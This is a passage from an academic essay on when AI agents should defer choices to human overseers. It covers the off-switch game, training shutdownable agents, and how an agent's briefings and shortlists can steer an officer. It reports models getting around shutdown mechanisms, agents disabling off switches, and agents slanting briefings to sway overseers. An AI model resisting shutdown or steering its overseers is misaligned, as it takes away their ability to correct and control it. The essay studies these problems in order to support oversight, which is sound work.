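The commitment argument is also limited when an agent acts for an organisation, because commitment makes an option right for the person who commits. The future physician commits her own life, but an officer who launches B risks other people's lives. Her willingness to stand behind a bold plan gives the ten people whom A would have saved no reason to accept it. If the rescue service has authorised her to settle such questions, she can perhaps commit the service, much as a committee's vote binds its members, but an overseer who merely happens to be on duty cannot. The argument therefore supports giving the choice to the principal or someone the principal has authorised,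 and it is strongest when that person is choosing about her own life.

### Whose attitude to risk

A choice between A and B also reflects how much somebody would give up for certainty. The officer, the rescue service and the company that designed the software may each want the agent to act on a different attitude to risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent stands in for. She assumes that such agents aren't yet responsible for what they do and so act as extensions of some human being. That person could be the user, the worker whom the machine replaces, or someone who controls many machines at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

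Her main example is close to plans A and B. A rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will save one person for certain, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more people on average, 1.5 against 1. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue even after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%, which still gives the gamble the higher average, at 1.02. The cautious person chooses the certain rescue because they dislike the risk of saving nobody, not because they value the third life less than the first.

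Standard AI design leaves no room for this attitude, because an agent built to maximise the expected number of lives saved always gambles. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they will accept, and neither rationality nor morality seems to single out one attitude. An agent that acts for a user should act on her attitude if it is reasonable. This is a reason to let the user choose, because a designer who builds one attitude into every copy overrides users who reasonably hold another.

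But Thoma then imagines someone who must settle a hundred such choices at once and has to choose the same way each time. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Insisting on certainty now looks unreasonably cautious. Designers are in this position because their software will make the choice many times. The same thing happens with A and B if the outcomes of different rescues are independent:

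| Number of rescues | Saved by always launching A | Average saved by always launching B | Chance that B saves fewer in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 120 | 38% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | under 1 in 10 million |

An officer who will face this choice once in her career can reasonably launch A, while a designer whose software will make it a thousand times can reasonably insist on B, since always launching A would almost certainly lose lives, about 2,000 on average. Their choices are consistent because they are making different decisions.

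The agent can't satisfy both. A common rule sometimes suits everybody. Thoma cites an argument that buyers of self-driving cars might each choose a selfish setting although all of them would prefer everyone to choose a more altruistic one, so a compulsory setting would give each buyer what she wants. With independent rescues, however, a cautious officer gains nothing from knowing that other officers are launching B too. If designers defer to users like her, they will knowingly supply software that almost certainly saves fewer people overall. If they don't, a few companies or regulators take over decisions that many separate people used to make, and the officer has to live with the result if a plan she would never have picked fails.

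Stochastic dominance doesn't settle the designer's choice either, at least before the agent allows for background uncertainty. Even over a thousand rescues, always launching B has a tiny chance of saving nobody, so it doesn't dominate always launching A. Somebody still has to choose, but in the designer's version they choose a policy once.

The argument from risk is also a weaker reason to consult the user every time than it looks. The user could state her attitude to risk in advance, and Thoma suggests that agents acting for users might come with adjustable risk settings. Where designers can't ask users, Thoma finds it attractive for them to build in the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes, a principle that the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. An agent that followed this principle would launch A without consulting anybody. The user needs to make the choice at the time only if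 she has no settled attitude, like the principal who thought any figure from 8 to 11 was defensible.

### Someone to answer for the choice

Suppose the agent launches B, the plan fails, and the families of the dead ask why the service gave up ten certain rescues. An argument for having a person choose can start from their question:

1. People whom a decision harms are entitled to ask somebody why it went the way it did.
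2. If the rule permitted both plans, nobody can truthfully reply that the rule required B.
3. Nobody can sensibly hold today's software responsible.
4. Someone who chose B, and could have chosen A, can give an answer and accept the consequences.
5. When the stakes are high, a person should therefore make the choices that the rule leaves open.

Wang offers some support for this. He says that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. He is discussing whether AI agents could ever be accountable, which he notes most philosophers doubt, but his point also applies to people. An officer who tossed a coin can explain why she tossed it, but not why the service launched B.

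Critics might reply that someone is answerable even without an overseer, because the designer who programmed the coin toss also made a decision and can defend tossing as quick, inexpensive and perhaps fair. Wang grants randomisation all these advantages. But the designer's answer explains a general policy, and families may reasonably expect more when lives were at stake and the agent had time to consult someone about the case.

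Control is a harder problem, because an overseer who didn't draw up the list of options has only partial control over the choice. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to blame users for choices that they had no part in designing and that make sense only from a designer's point of view. Yet the law sometimes does hold users liable. In Germany, she reports, individual users are liable for damage caused by parking distance control systems.

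According to Thoma, anyone who will be held responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from their own position. The user's position and the designer's can call for different choices, so not all of these claims can be met. Thoma thinks this counts against the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does.

A permissive rule may help here because it divides the decision. The designer is responsible for the options that the rule excluded, and the overseer is responsible for her pick. This works if the rule excludes only plans that both would reject, as dominance does with C and D, but not if it settles a question on which they could reasonably differ. The tolerance rule with a margin of 10% left only B, so the designer who set the margin made the choice and should be held responsible for it.

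The officer can explain her choice even though the reasons did not settle it. She can't show that B was better than A, but she can say what she considered and why she thought a chance of saving fourteen more people was worth the risk, and the service can ask whether she took the decision seriously. She may well feel responsible whether or not she made the choice. Thoma observes that users are often closer to the harm than designers, and may see it happen and have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible without having had any control is a considerable burden, which is a further reason to give users some control.

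Compensating victims is a separate matter from explaining the choice. Luck partly determines which self-driving car meets a dangerous situation, so making its owner pay may be unfair. Thoma discusses a proposal to hold all the users of a system responsible together, and says that making the company responsible would also avoid this unfairness. A common fund could pay the victims while the person who chose still explained her choice.

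### If the agent can predict the choice

An agent that had studied the officer's decisions for years might predict that she would launch A, and launch it without asking her. If the prediction was right, the service would get the plan she would have chosen, only sooner.

Such predictions will often be hard to make. If the officer would have tossed a fair coin, no forecast could be right more than half the time on average. Goodman cites psychological research finding that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and answer differently when choosing between things than when pricing them. There may then be no settled preference for the agent to discover. The choice can still be predictable, since a friend may know that you always end up taking the cheaper holiday. But Villiger points out that prediction gets harder as options become less alike, because fewer past choices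 bear on them. A streaming service can more easily learn which of two films a viewer will prefer than whether she would rather watch one or clean the bathroom. Rescue coordinators seldom face a choice like A or B more than once, so their records would contain little to learn from.

If the prediction is accurate, the argument from risk loses almost all its force, since the agent is then acting on the user's attitude to risk, as the argument required. The designer's objection remains, because acting on a thousand correct forecasts for cautious officers would still save about 2,000 fewer people than launching B every time.

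The commitment argument holds up better. Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes choices that lead to a life-changing event from choices in which the choosing itself changes the person. Imagine software that correctly predicts that a student would commit to medicine over philosophy and enrols her. She gets the career she would have chosen, but not the further reason for it that committing herself would have given her. She could still commit to medicine later, but the software has already closed off philosophy. This loss hardly matters in a choice between desserts. In the rescue, the officer is not deciding about her own life, so it is hard to say that she loses much either.

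An agent would also struggle to tell when its prediction deprives someone of a commitment, since records of choices don't separate commitments from ordinary preferences. Villiger thinks a conversation with a language model may help someone find her own reason, or the model may produce a sentence that she recognises as a reason and adopts. If she just asked the model what to do and obeyed it, she would not be committing herself, because she would have no reason of her own for the choice.

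Responsibility becomes less clear when the officer lets the agent act on forecasts. She can answer for that decision, as a manager answers for a deputy, but she can't explain how she weighed A against B, because she never did. When a forecast is wrong, she also has to answer for a launch she would not have ordered.

Even a good record of accuracy can mislead. Villiger repeats the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's warning that an algorithm can improve its predictions by changing people's preferences to fit them. A viewer who only moderately likes a type of film may come to like it more if a streaming service keeps recommending it, since repeated exposure tends to increase liking. Also, once the agent acts on its forecasts, the officer no longer makes the choices needed to check them. She would have to keep deciding some cases herself to show whether the agent still predicted her correctly.

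### Principals who disagree

When an agent acts for several people, even perfect prediction of each person's preferences may not produce an answer. Suppose three friends ask an agent to book one holiday. Two of the three prefer Lisbon to Barcelona, two prefer Barcelona to a walking tour, and two prefer the walking tour to Lisbon. These majority preferences form a cycle, as the permissible orderings of four options did, so the agent has no group choice to predict.

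The friends need a way to decide, such as drawing lots or letting each choose in turn. If they would normally talk it over, having the agent predict the outcome instead would leave them without an actual agreement, and the friend predicted to lose the argument would have no chance to win it. Laitinen and Sahlgren raise much the same objection to designers who try to make a committee's decision in advance.

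Thoma discusses the principle that companies and governments should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. One way to respect it is to let each person decide within her own sphere, for example by choosing the settings of her own car. The friends could do this by travelling separately, but a rescue service with one crew can't carry out both plans. Another way is to find a rule that everyone can accept from their own point of view. Three agencies that jointly run the rescue agent might agree to vote or to appoint a chair. Before they bargain, they have to settle whether they are deciding about tonight's launch or about every future launch, since an agency that would accept B as a general policy might refuse it for a single rescue. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that when robots affect other people's lives, as self-driving cars do, perhaps those people should have a say too.

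So requiring a human to make the choice is not enough. The agent may have left both plans open because the hospital ranks A higher and the coastguard ranks B higher. If the overseer works for the coastguard and shares its view, she will launch B every time. The hospital might then prefer a coin toss, which would give plan A an even chance.

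## Whether the agent will stay neutral about what the person picks

Even after an overseer is agreed on, the choice may not be hers, because the agent writes the briefing she reads and could word it to push her towards plan A or plan B. The hope is that an agent with no preference between the plans would have no reason to do this.

### An agent with nothing to gain

Suppose the officer has read a briefing and is equally likely to launch A or B. The agent could send a second briefing that argues for A and raises the chance that she launches it to 90%. Preparing it would delay the launch, so whichever plan she chose would save one fewer person if it succeeded. An agent that ranked A well above B might accept that loss. If an agent that ranks neither plan above the other sent the briefing, it would seem to be giving up a life for nothing. A neutral agent, meaning one that will not sacrifice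 anything to influence which permissible option the overseer picks, would not send it.

The dominance rule doesn't support this argument. Without the second briefing, the chance of saving at least nine people is 75%, and the chance of saving 24 is 25%. With it, the chance of saving at least nine rises to 95%, but the chance of saving 24 falls to zero. Neither course dominates the other, so an agent that only avoids dominated options may send the briefing and lose the life.

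Agents with several value functions have the same problem. In the holiday example, one function scored Lisbon at 6.8 and Barcelona at 6.2, and the other reversed the scores. Raising the chance of Lisbon from 50% to 90% is worth 0.24 points by the first function, so giving up less than that to do it is a net gain. By the second function, giving up anything to do it is a net loss. Since the trade is better by one function and worse by the other, the agent may make it.

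So neutrality needs its own premise, and Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) supply one in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They assume that an agent with no preference between two uncertain prospects will prefer not to give something up to shift probability from one to the other. They compare an agent that breaks this condition to a person who decides by tossing a coin and then gives something up to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such behaviour because it is wasteful, since the person could have picked the favoured option directly.

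That defence suits an agent that is free to choose for itself. If the agent must leave the choice to the officer, it can get A launched only by influencing her, so giving something up to do that is less obviously foolish. The condition can still be defended more simply, on the grounds that the agent gains nothing by replacing one plan with another that it doesn't rank higher. But designers would have to build the condition in or train the agent to satisfy it, because they can't infer it from both plans being permissible.

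### Why handing over needs its own rule

An agent that doesn't mind which plan goes ahead has no particular reason to consult anyone, and a rule that permits both plan A and plan B lets it carry out either. Thornley and colleagues assume that their agents never choose an option when they prefer another available one, and that they choose at random among the remaining options. Under that assumption, the agent makes the final choice itself.

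The dominance rule can even forbid asking. Suppose the agent predicts that the officer is equally likely to choose A or B, and that waiting for her answer would mean one fewer survivor if the plan succeeded. If the agent instead tossed a fair coin and launched at once, A and B would still be equally likely, and one more person would survive whenever the plan succeeded. Tossing the coin therefore dominates asking, so an agent that judged its options only by the number of people saved would be right, by its own rule, never to ask in cases like this.

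The reasons for giving the choice to a person concern who chooses, and the number of remaining options doesn't reflect them. Designers therefore need a separate instruction, such as "ask the officer whenever more than one plan remains and lives are at stake". This instruction has to take priority over comparisons of outcomes, or the agent will toss a coin instead of asking.

Benavoli and colleagues work out how such a priority could operate for shutdown. If designers give an agent a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction, the agent might still disobey when it has enough tasks left, because their combined value could exceed the bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, since every obedient option would then have infinite value and the agent couldn't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares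 options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the value of the task only to break ties.

An instruction to ask could also be ranked first. Benavoli and colleagues warn that strict priorities are harder to apply when instructions are vague or outcomes uncertain. A robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. "Ask when several plans remain" is a clearer instruction, but an agent could follow it and still control which plans the officer sees. Benavoli and colleagues leave implementing the ranking in real systems to future work.

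### Steering that costs nothing

Thornley and colleagues' condition only rules out influencing the person's choice when the agent must give something up to do so. The agent can still influence the choice when it gives up nothing, for example by putting A at the top of the page or by describing B as an even chance that everyone dies instead of an even chance of saving 24.

For shutdown, they close this gap by also assuming that, for each way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent likes at least as well at every possible running time and better at some. This is plausible for resistance that takes effort, such as copying itself to another server, since the agent could have spent that effort on its task. But the assumption is much less plausible for briefings. The agent has to choose an order and wording for the plans in any case, so a slanted briefing may take no more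 work than a balanced one.

If the agent chose at random among wordings that carried no penalty, it would push officers towards B as often as towards A. The pushes would roughly cancel over many rescues, but each officer would still be pushed one way or the other. A designer could try to discourage slanting by setting a standard format and penalising the agent for departing from it. A neutral agent would then keep to the format, but the penalty would not prevent slanted wording that the format allows.

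The agent may also benefit from influencing her. Suppose officers decide faster when a briefing recommends a plan, and the time saved means one more survivor if the plan succeeds. Recommending A or B at random, with equal probability, would then dominate sending a balanced briefing. So even an agent with no preference between the plans would have a reason to push each officer towards one or the other.

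Side effects can also be tied to one of the options. Suppose a travel company earns commission on Lisbon and adds a bonus for it to the scores that guide its agent. Lisbon trails Barcelona by 0.6 on the second value function, so any bonus above 0.6 puts Lisbon ahead on both. The traveller's list might still include both cities if the agent draws it up from her values alone, but the agent now prefers Lisbon and has a reason to put some effort into persuading her. A bonus of 0.3 would not create this preference, just as a slightly cheaper flight didn't settle the traveller's own choice. Incommensurability therefore partly protects against small side effects, but only if it holds in the ranking that guides everything the agent does, including how it writes to her.

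### Deferring because the person knows more

An agent that maximises expected utility can have a reason to ask the person, because she may know something it doesn't. A neutral agent lacks this reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and let her stop it. Switching off is worth zero. A rational human stops the robot exactly when its action would be worth less than zero to her, so by waiting for her decision, the robot avoids the bad actions and still takes the good ones.

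The same reasoning applies to a choice between two plans. If U(A) and U(B) are what the plans are worth to the principal and E stands for the expected value, then

E[max(U(A), U(B))] ≥ max(E[U(A)], E[U(B)]).

The left side is the value of asking someone who knows what both plans are worth and picks the better one. The right side is the value of acting on the agent's best guess. So if asking has no downside of its own, asking such a person is never worse than acting alone, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks either plan might be the better one.

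For example, suppose plan A is worth 10 to the principal, and plan B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 16. Only she knows which. If the agent acts alone, it expects 10 from either plan. If it asks her, she will pick B when it is worth 16 and A otherwise, so the agent expects 13, the average of 16 and 10.

Now suppose the principal picks the wrong plan with probability e, and asking her reduces the payoff by c. A mistake always lowers the payoff by 6, because she either takes 10 when she could have had 16 or takes 4 when she could have had 10. The expected payoff from asking is therefore 13 − 6e − c, which exceeds 10 only if 6e + c is below 3.

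| Chance of error (e) | Cost of asking (c) | Value of asking | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10.8 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The reason to ask also weakens as the agent learns. If it becomes 90% confident that B is worth 16, launching B without asking is worth 14.8 and asking someone who never errs is worth 15.4, so the gain from asking has fallen from 3 to 0.6. Even if asking takes no time or money, the agent should now stop asking anyone who errs more than one time in ten, because in this example asking helps only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent.

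Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about its action's worth follows a normal distribution. Its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that belief. The term π′ measures how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its worth to her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is the robot's best move when Δ is positive. So the incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. It shrinks when she often overrules a robot that has strong grounds for its guess. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

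Designers could keep the agent's incentive to defer strong by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this made the robot less valuable to the human, especially when it had more actions to choose among. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A robot that is sure what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off, but a very uncertain robot is too inefficient to be useful.

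An agent that asks for this reason also has a reason to steer. Suppose a standing rule makes the agent that is 90% confident in B ask a principal who errs 20% of the time. If she chooses without its influence, it will get 14.2 on average. If it could make sure that she picked B, it would get 14.8, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.6 to do so. It would regard this as helping her, but a neutral agent wouldn't do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a related weakness. In their model, the robot can learn about the human's utility only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the off switch, consult those and then decide for itself.

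The off-switch argument also assumes that either one plan is better for the principal or the plans tie. If the plans are incommensurable for her, there is no number for the agent to discover, and the left side of the inequality has no single value. The argument therefore supports asking her when she has information the agent lacks, but it doesn't explain why the agent should hand over a choice that remains hard when both of them have all the facts.

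### People who look erratic when forced to choose

Hard choices can also weaken the off-switch argument in ordinary cases, because they affect how an agent interprets people's past decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) introduced Benavoli and colleagues' model of a robot that learns a person's utility from a set of her choices. Once the robot is certain what she wants, it has no reason to defer to her if she is prone to error.

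An agent can mistake changes in a person's priorities for errors. Suppose the traveller cares about value for money and architecture, and the weight she gives to value for money varies around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten points. At equal weights, Lisbon scores 6.75 and Barcelona 6.5, because the flight to Lisbon is cheaper. But when her weight on value for money falls below about 46%, which happens about 35% of the time, she picks Barcelona. An agent that has settled on equal weights will treat all those bookings as errors. It will estimate that letting her choose is worth about 6.66, less than the 6.75 for Lisbon, so it will book Lisbon without asking.

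Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person whose weights vary in this way looks, to the robot, like someone who has a single utility function and tends to make errors. She looks most erratic when her two utility functions conflict. A permissive rule would leave those choices to her, but they are the ones where the robot has the least reason to ask her.

Benavoli and colleagues say this affects how companies train language models. In a common method, a person sees two answers and says which is better, but she has no way to record that she can't compare them. Developers then train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model to score well on it. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start". They propose letting people report that options are incomparable and having the agent learn several utility functions. They also show that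 a standard statistical method can recover two hidden utilities from a hundred such choices, although the data were artificial. But a rater in a hurry might report that two options are incomparable to avoid thinking, and the agent would then learn that easy comparisons were hard.

With incomparability allowed, they obtain the following results for deferring:

| | Agent is certain of her utilities | Agent is uncertain |
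|---|---|---|
| Person chooses without error | Never dominated | Never dominated |
| Person sometimes errs | Always dominated | Depends on the case |

The remedy restores the good results for a person who chooses without error, because the agent no longer mistakes her hard choices for errors. But when deferring is merely undominated, rather than best, the agent may also be free to do something else. Benavoli and colleagues' robot stays undecided in such cases and takes no action. The agent therefore still needs a rule that requires it to ask.

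In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, robots that learned from 30 noisy choices never deferred if they kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility, but did defer if they kept track of their uncertainty, even when they calculated it only approximately. They also found that if each message burdens the person, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, even to someone who never errs. They conclude that people who value their role as supervisors shouldn't penalise the agent for messaging them. A traveller who gives her booking agent a low rating whenever it asks a question raises c in the off-switch inequality, and may end up with an agent that doesn't ask.

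### Training agents not to care when they are shut down

Researchers have taken the neutrality argument furthest in work on shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of tasks. A theorem Thornley proved in 2024 may explain why. Under certain conditions, an agent with complete preferences will prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and cause it if it expects to do more good by being off.

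Thornley's proposal gives up completeness only for runs that differ in when the shutdown comes. Between runs of the same length, the agent still has preferences. It might prefer collecting four coins to two before a shutdown at noon, but have no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends at midnight. Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring one option if it always picks it over the other, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

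Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe the rule that such an agent should follow when it can't be sure how long it will run. The agent adds up what it would achieve at each possible running time and ignores how likely each one is. Suppose an agent will achieve 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, and the two are equally likely. It could disable its off switch, which would reduce what it achieves by 0.1 in either run but make the long run 99% likely. An agent that maximises expected utility compares 3 with about 3.88 and disables the switch. An agent following the rule compares 2 + 4 = 6 with 1.9 + 3.9 = 5.8 and leaves the switch alone. Cullen and colleagues liken this to how you might act if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

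The same rule could apply to an overseer's pick, so that the agent would have preferences only between outcomes that follow the same pick. It would try to carry out A well if the officer chose A and B well if she chose B, and it would treat her chance of choosing each as fixed. This would rule out the second briefing, which uses resources, but not steering that uses none. It also would not make the agent ask the officer to choose in the first place. The experiments so far concern running times, and none has an overseer choosing between plans.

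In those experiments, Thornley and colleagues placed simple agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. They ran the same grid many times and reduced the reward for running times that the agent had already chosen often. For a coin worth c, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the run number, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current running time, k is the number of possible running times, m is the most the agent could have collected in the time it chose, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ at 0.9 and two running times, the agent's reward on the second run is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and by about 1.05 if it switches. But the agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose the running time at random and then collect as much as it can in that time.

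The researchers measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of running time, which is 1 for an even split between two times and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects in the time it has chosen.

| Experiment | Agent and training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley and colleagues | Simple agent, ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
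| Thornley and colleagues | Simple agent, new reward | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cullen and colleagues | Neural network (PPO), new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Cullen and colleagues | Neural network (A2C), new reward | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cullen and colleagues | Language model, new reward | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The simple agents with the ordinary reward pressed the delay button almost every time, and those with the new reward pressed it about half the time. Thornley and colleagues trained each simple agent on a single grid, whereas Cullen and colleagues tested their neural networks on 200 grids not used in training. The new reward produced more useful agents than an ordinary reward did, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, two standard training algorithms. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from learning the training grids too closely. The language model answered multiple-choice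 questions about such grids.

The usefulness measure does not penalise an agent for choosing a short run with few coins available. An agent can also get a middling neutrality score while strongly favouring one running time. Thornley and colleagues report that neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to picking one running time about 89% of the time. They argue that an agent with such uneven odds would still not give anything up to change them. But in a briefing, it would matter a great deal if an agent favoured plan A nine times out of ten, even if it gave up nothing to do so.

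An agent's refusal to give anything up to influence when it is shut down is what keeps it from resisting shutdown. Choosing evenly between running times is a separate property, though Thornley and colleagues offer an argument, which they call "somewhat speculative", that it leads to this refusal. A later post about the work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a more direct test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a situation unlike their training, the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, this was each model's most likely answer on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards on 1% or fewer.

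That is a large improvement, but a neutral agent would never pay. An agent that pays with probability 0.3 at each of five independent chances will pay at least once about 83% of the time. The test also used models far smaller than the most capable ones, and an agent that writes briefings could influence people in many more ways.

Thornley and colleagues regard neutrality as a backup in case an agent learns the wrong goals. They admit that training an agent to be neutral might fail for the same reasons as training it to have the right goals, but they think neutrality is simpler and so easier to reward correctly. An agent with incomplete preferences can also make a series of permissible choices that leaves it with something worse than it started with. And neutrality about the officer's pick would not correct a bad ranking of the ways to carry it out, so an agent with the wrong goals could leave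 her free to choose A and then carry out A badly.

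## What a person controls when a machine writes the list

A neutral agent has nothing to gain from the officer's pick, but it still writes the list she picks from. Engineers have long treated this as a distinct way to divide work between a person and a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators remotely steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and examined how the operator's control depends on the degree of automation. That work led to a ten-level scale. In the version later writers usually reproduce, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists every alternative at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

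Full automation left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of such jobs. Engineers therefore found the middle of the scale appealing. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), intermediate levels were discussed as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on.

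An agent with a permissive rule works at level 3 whether it strikes out C and D and shows the officer A and B, or finds forty permissible plans and shows her three. Her position is very different in the two cases, but the scale records only who performs each step, not how much the person controls. Here, a person controls an outcome to the extent that it would change if what she had reason to want changed. One can test a design by holding the situation fixed, varying the overseer's reasons and checking whether the outcome changes to match. If the officer would rather wait twenty minutes for a second crew but the list contains only A and B, her preference makes no difference to what happens. She controls which of the two plans goes ahead, but everything else is controlled by whoever shaped the list.

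### The right to decide and effective control

Economists have described the same problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have a right to direct the board, but the top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects that the divisions send up.

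In their model a principal hires an agent to look into several projects that seem identical at first. She finds out what all the projects are worth with probability E, and he does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, he proposes the project that suits him best and she accepts it, since choosing blind could leave her with something much worse. His favourite brings her, on average, a fraction α of the profit she would get from her own. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, and counting the best profit as 1, she can expect

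E + (1 − E) × e × α.

Suppose the agent is informed 90% of the time and his preferred project gives the principal, on average, half the benefit of her own preferred project (α = 0.5). If she is informed 80% of the time, she expects 0.89 of the full benefit, and his proposal decides 18% of cases. If she has too many projects to supervise and is informed only 10% of the time, she expects about 0.51, and his proposal decides 81% of cases. Her power to overrule him is the same in both situations. Aghion and Tirole also name urgency as a cause of this shift, because a superior in a hurry has no time to investigate. An overseer who approves out of habit likewise keeps the power to overrule but lets the agent's proposals decide.

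In the model, the party without the right to decide also chooses a subset of the projects and passes on what he has learned about them, which corresponds to writing the shortlist. A manager who does her own research can discover projects he left out. The officer usually can't, because the agent's list is her main source of information about what is possible. Her E is close to zero for every plan the list omits, however carefully she reads the plans it includes.

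Aghion and Tirole quote a definition of authority by Herbert Simon that fits permissive rules surprisingly well. In Simon's account, a worker generally accepts the boss's authority only if her orders stay within a given subset of possible actions, his "area of acceptance". The agent is in the worker's position, and the officer can give it orders only within the area its rule marks out. Some of these limits are desirable, since a hospital may not want a tired doctor to be able to choose a treatment it has banned. But whoever wrote the rule sets the limits, and the officer doesn't control them just because she gives the final order.

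Giving the principal the last word can even reduce what she hears. In the model, a subordinate who could make her investigation easier keeps quiet if he expects to gain more when she stays ignorant and accepts his favourite than when she finds her own. For example, a subordinate who is informed 90% of the time, and who would get half his possible benefit from her favourite, says nothing. If he had the right to decide himself, he would lose nothing by informing her. A neutral agent has no favourite among the permissible plans and so lacks this motive for silence, unlike the travel agent with a commission on Lisbon.

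### Forty plans, three on the page

The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose forty plans pass the agent's rule, and the principal, if she studied them, would give each an independent value between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. Forty random points divide the range into 41 gaps of equal expected length, so the best plan has an average value of 40/41, or 0.976. The best of the three worst plans has an average value of 3/41, or 0.073. The best of three plans chosen at random has an average value of 3/4.

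| What the overseer sees | Expected value of the best plan shown | Expected value of a random plan from those shown | What her choosing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty | 0.976 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| The three best for the principal | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.024 |
| Three at random | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| The three worst for the principal | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.024 |

In every row, the overseer has the same formal right to choose. She reads the list, picks the plan she likes best and gives the order. But picking from the three worst plans is far worse than drawing one at random from all forty, which would be worth 0.5 on average. If the service judged its arrangements only by whether a person made the final choice, it would prefer giving her the three worst plans to drawing at random.

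A list of the three worst plans will rarely arise by chance. Forty plans yield 9,880 possible lists of three, and only one of them contains the three worst. Such a list suggests that the filter scores plans by something opposed to what the principal wants. A booking agent could produce one if it ranked trips by commission and the trips travellers liked least paid the most.

Showing the principal the three best plans serves her as well as showing all forty, although her choice among the three adds almost nothing. Whether she controls the outcome then depends on why the agent listed those three. If it chose them because they suit her, and would have listed others had she wanted something else, her reasons shaped the outcome before she saw the list. If it listed the three most popular plans and they happen to match her current tastes, the result is equally good, but the list will not change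 when her tastes do.

The calculation gives each plan a single value, so it doesn't cover plans that the principal finds incommensurable. It also assumes that the plans differ independently. If thirty of the forty were small variations on one rescue, the principal would lose little if the agent left most of them out, so how an agent should shorten a long list depends heavily on how similar the options are.

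### Tracking reasons and tracing outcomes

The most detailed account of what the officer might be missing comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners want such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but few have said what the phrase requires. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, intended as requirements for designers.

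They first reject the idea that a person's presence is enough for control. Someone "in the loop" may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful. Their example is an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. An officer who picks from three badly chosen plans has more to do, but her position is similar.

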